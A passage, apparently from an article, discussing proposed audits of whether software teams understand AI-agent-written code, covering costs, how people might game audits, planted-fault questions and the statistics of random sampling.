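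After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release software and have to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, and a failure must not affect anyone's performance review. If the meeting does not take place in time, the work is on hold until it does.

The grade is for understanding the code, not for its correctness. A team might pass if it knows that its retries can charge a customer twice and can explain why it put off the repair. The shop would still have the fault, but an auditor is far better off with a fault the team understands than with one nobody can explain.

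### Cost, coaching and sampling

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the company's work to train the auditors and give them access. That is roughly 45 hours of an auditor's time per audit and 7 hours from the people audited. This is little time for an AI company but a lot for a shop with four programmers, which would do better to have one of them question another for an hour about the payment code. It is harder to estimate what a company would lose by stopping a release, and a company under pressure might prefer auditors who seldom stop one. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want someone other than the company to choose the auditors.

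People could also prepare for the audit without understanding their work. Short notice limits last-minute study, but a contributor could still memorize an agent's summary of the code every week and answer most general questions from it. Auditors can depart from their agenda if an answer sounds rehearsed. They also look for evidence from the time of the work, such as decision records. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because an agent can write a decision record that no person has read.

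Questions that require a prediction are harder to prepare for. The auditors could change one line in a copy of the code and ask what would happen, or plant a fault and see whether the contributors find it, as Oertel and colleagues did. Some preparation would still be useful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This result and the memory experiments suggest that expecting an audit could improve understanding, even in teams that auditors never visit.

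Auditors who check only a random sample of contributions can miss failures. If a share f of contributions would fail and the auditors pick n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

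Seventeen audits a quarter would thus almost certainly reveal that 25% of a company's work is poorly understood, but would not identify most of that work. If the company had 500 contributions that quarter, 125 of them would fail an audit, and the auditors would find about four. Even if all 17 passed, as many as 16% of the contributions could still fail if audited, at 95% confidence. The table also assumes that an audit always detects poor understanding. If it does so only half the time, the company needs about 35 audits where the table gives 17.

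Random audits can therefore detect a general decline, which is the purpose Bodkin and colleagues have in mind, but they offer little protection against a single misunderstood payment file. To catch that file, auditors have to choose which work to check by risk. As with any risk classifier, they may then miss a problem in work that everybody rated as safe.

It is also unproven that people who pass such an audit catch more errors. Oertel and colleagues found that participants who rated their own understanding higher found faults faster, which is encouraging but indirect evidence. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if their pilot found few gaps, this could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit can't detect when they don't. Planting a few faults in a copy of each audited contribution would help separate these explanations, because if the audit works, teams that pass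 should find more of the faults than teams that fail.
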